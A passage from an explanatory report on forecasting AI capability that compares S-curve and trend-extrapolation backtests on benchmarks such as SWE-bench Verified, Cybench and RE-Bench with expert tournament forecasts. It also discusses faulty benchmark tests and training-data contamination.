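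The simple S-curve put the ceiling too low, as Wagenvoort's simulated fits tended to do, but this error doesn't rule out a ceiling. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) added S-curves together instead of multiplying them. They estimated that the current wave of AI would grow fastest around 2024 and expected it to fade between 2035 and 2040. Their data count notable AI systems and research papers, not capability, so the jump in measured capability since then neither supports nor refutes their forecast.

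### Backtests on benchmark scores

One successful forecast and one failure are weak evidence about a method. Farmer and Lafond had thousands of hindcasts, but the nearest equivalent for AI capability is much smaller. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting rules on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then forecast each group after the first by fitting each rule to all the earlier groups.

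Two of the rules used an S-curve to predict the benchmark score directly from an input (release date or training computation). The other four first fitted a straight line from the input to a general measure of capability, and then an S-curve from that measure to the score. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. The other, PC-1, was the single number that best summarised a model's results on the other benchmarks.

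| Intermediate measure | Typical error from training computation | Typical error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The errors are root mean squares, in percentage points of the score, for frontier models only. Release date predicted scores more accurately than training computation whenever the rule included a measure of general capability. Training computation leaves out improvements in algorithms, which release date captures along with larger budgets. This result supports extrapolating capability over short periods without first modelling its costs.

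However, the test covers only short periods, some of them just two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer ones. Almost all the models also predate the spread of reasoning models, so the test leaves out the change that a constant trend would have predicted worst. The cross-validation by Nguyen and Fithian is newer and more thorough, but it holds back groups of tasks instead of later models, so it tests how well a curve measures current models without testing its predictions of future ones.

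Pimpale and colleagues also used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, they expected models to score 54% in a simple set-up and 87% with the best available tools and prompts. On Cybench, a test of computer security skills, they expected 55% and 66%. They forecast 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where an expert scores 1.

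The software forecast shows why even a prediction with a date and a number can be hard to score. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved everything correctly might therefore score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. A forecast of 87% therefore partly predicts how many of the faulty problems models will pass by memorising the accepted answers.

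Their ranges were wide even without such problems. They expected the best systems to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For an expert's score on RE-Bench, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They calculated these intervals by refitting the curves to random resamples of past models. This method accounts for uncertainty about the trend but not for future shocks, so by Farmer and Lafond's reasoning the intervals are still too narrow.

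### Expert panels and trend lines

In energy, statistical models have forecast costs better than experts have, and the first results of the 2022 tournament show a similar pattern for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probabilities that participants gave to four outcomes that then occurred:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
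|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four errors in the same direction are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on all four. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, though. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

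Across all 38 questions that had resolved, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made it slightly more accurate than assuming no change but not more accurate than extending the trend. The questions covered nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI, and the simple rules benefited because little happened on many of them. The results alone therefore can't establish that extending a trend predicts AI better than experts do.

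The spending forecasts are more direct evidence, since the participants saw a steep trend and predicted a much flatter one. According to Hadshar, several participants forecasting chip prices used outdated figures and unknowingly predicted that the cheapest computation would cost more in the future than it already did. Fitting a trend line to current data avoids that mistake.

Unlike a trend line, expert forecasts can in principle account for a future break in the trend. The tournament closed about 18 months before the break that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, and its participants expected slower progress than occurred.
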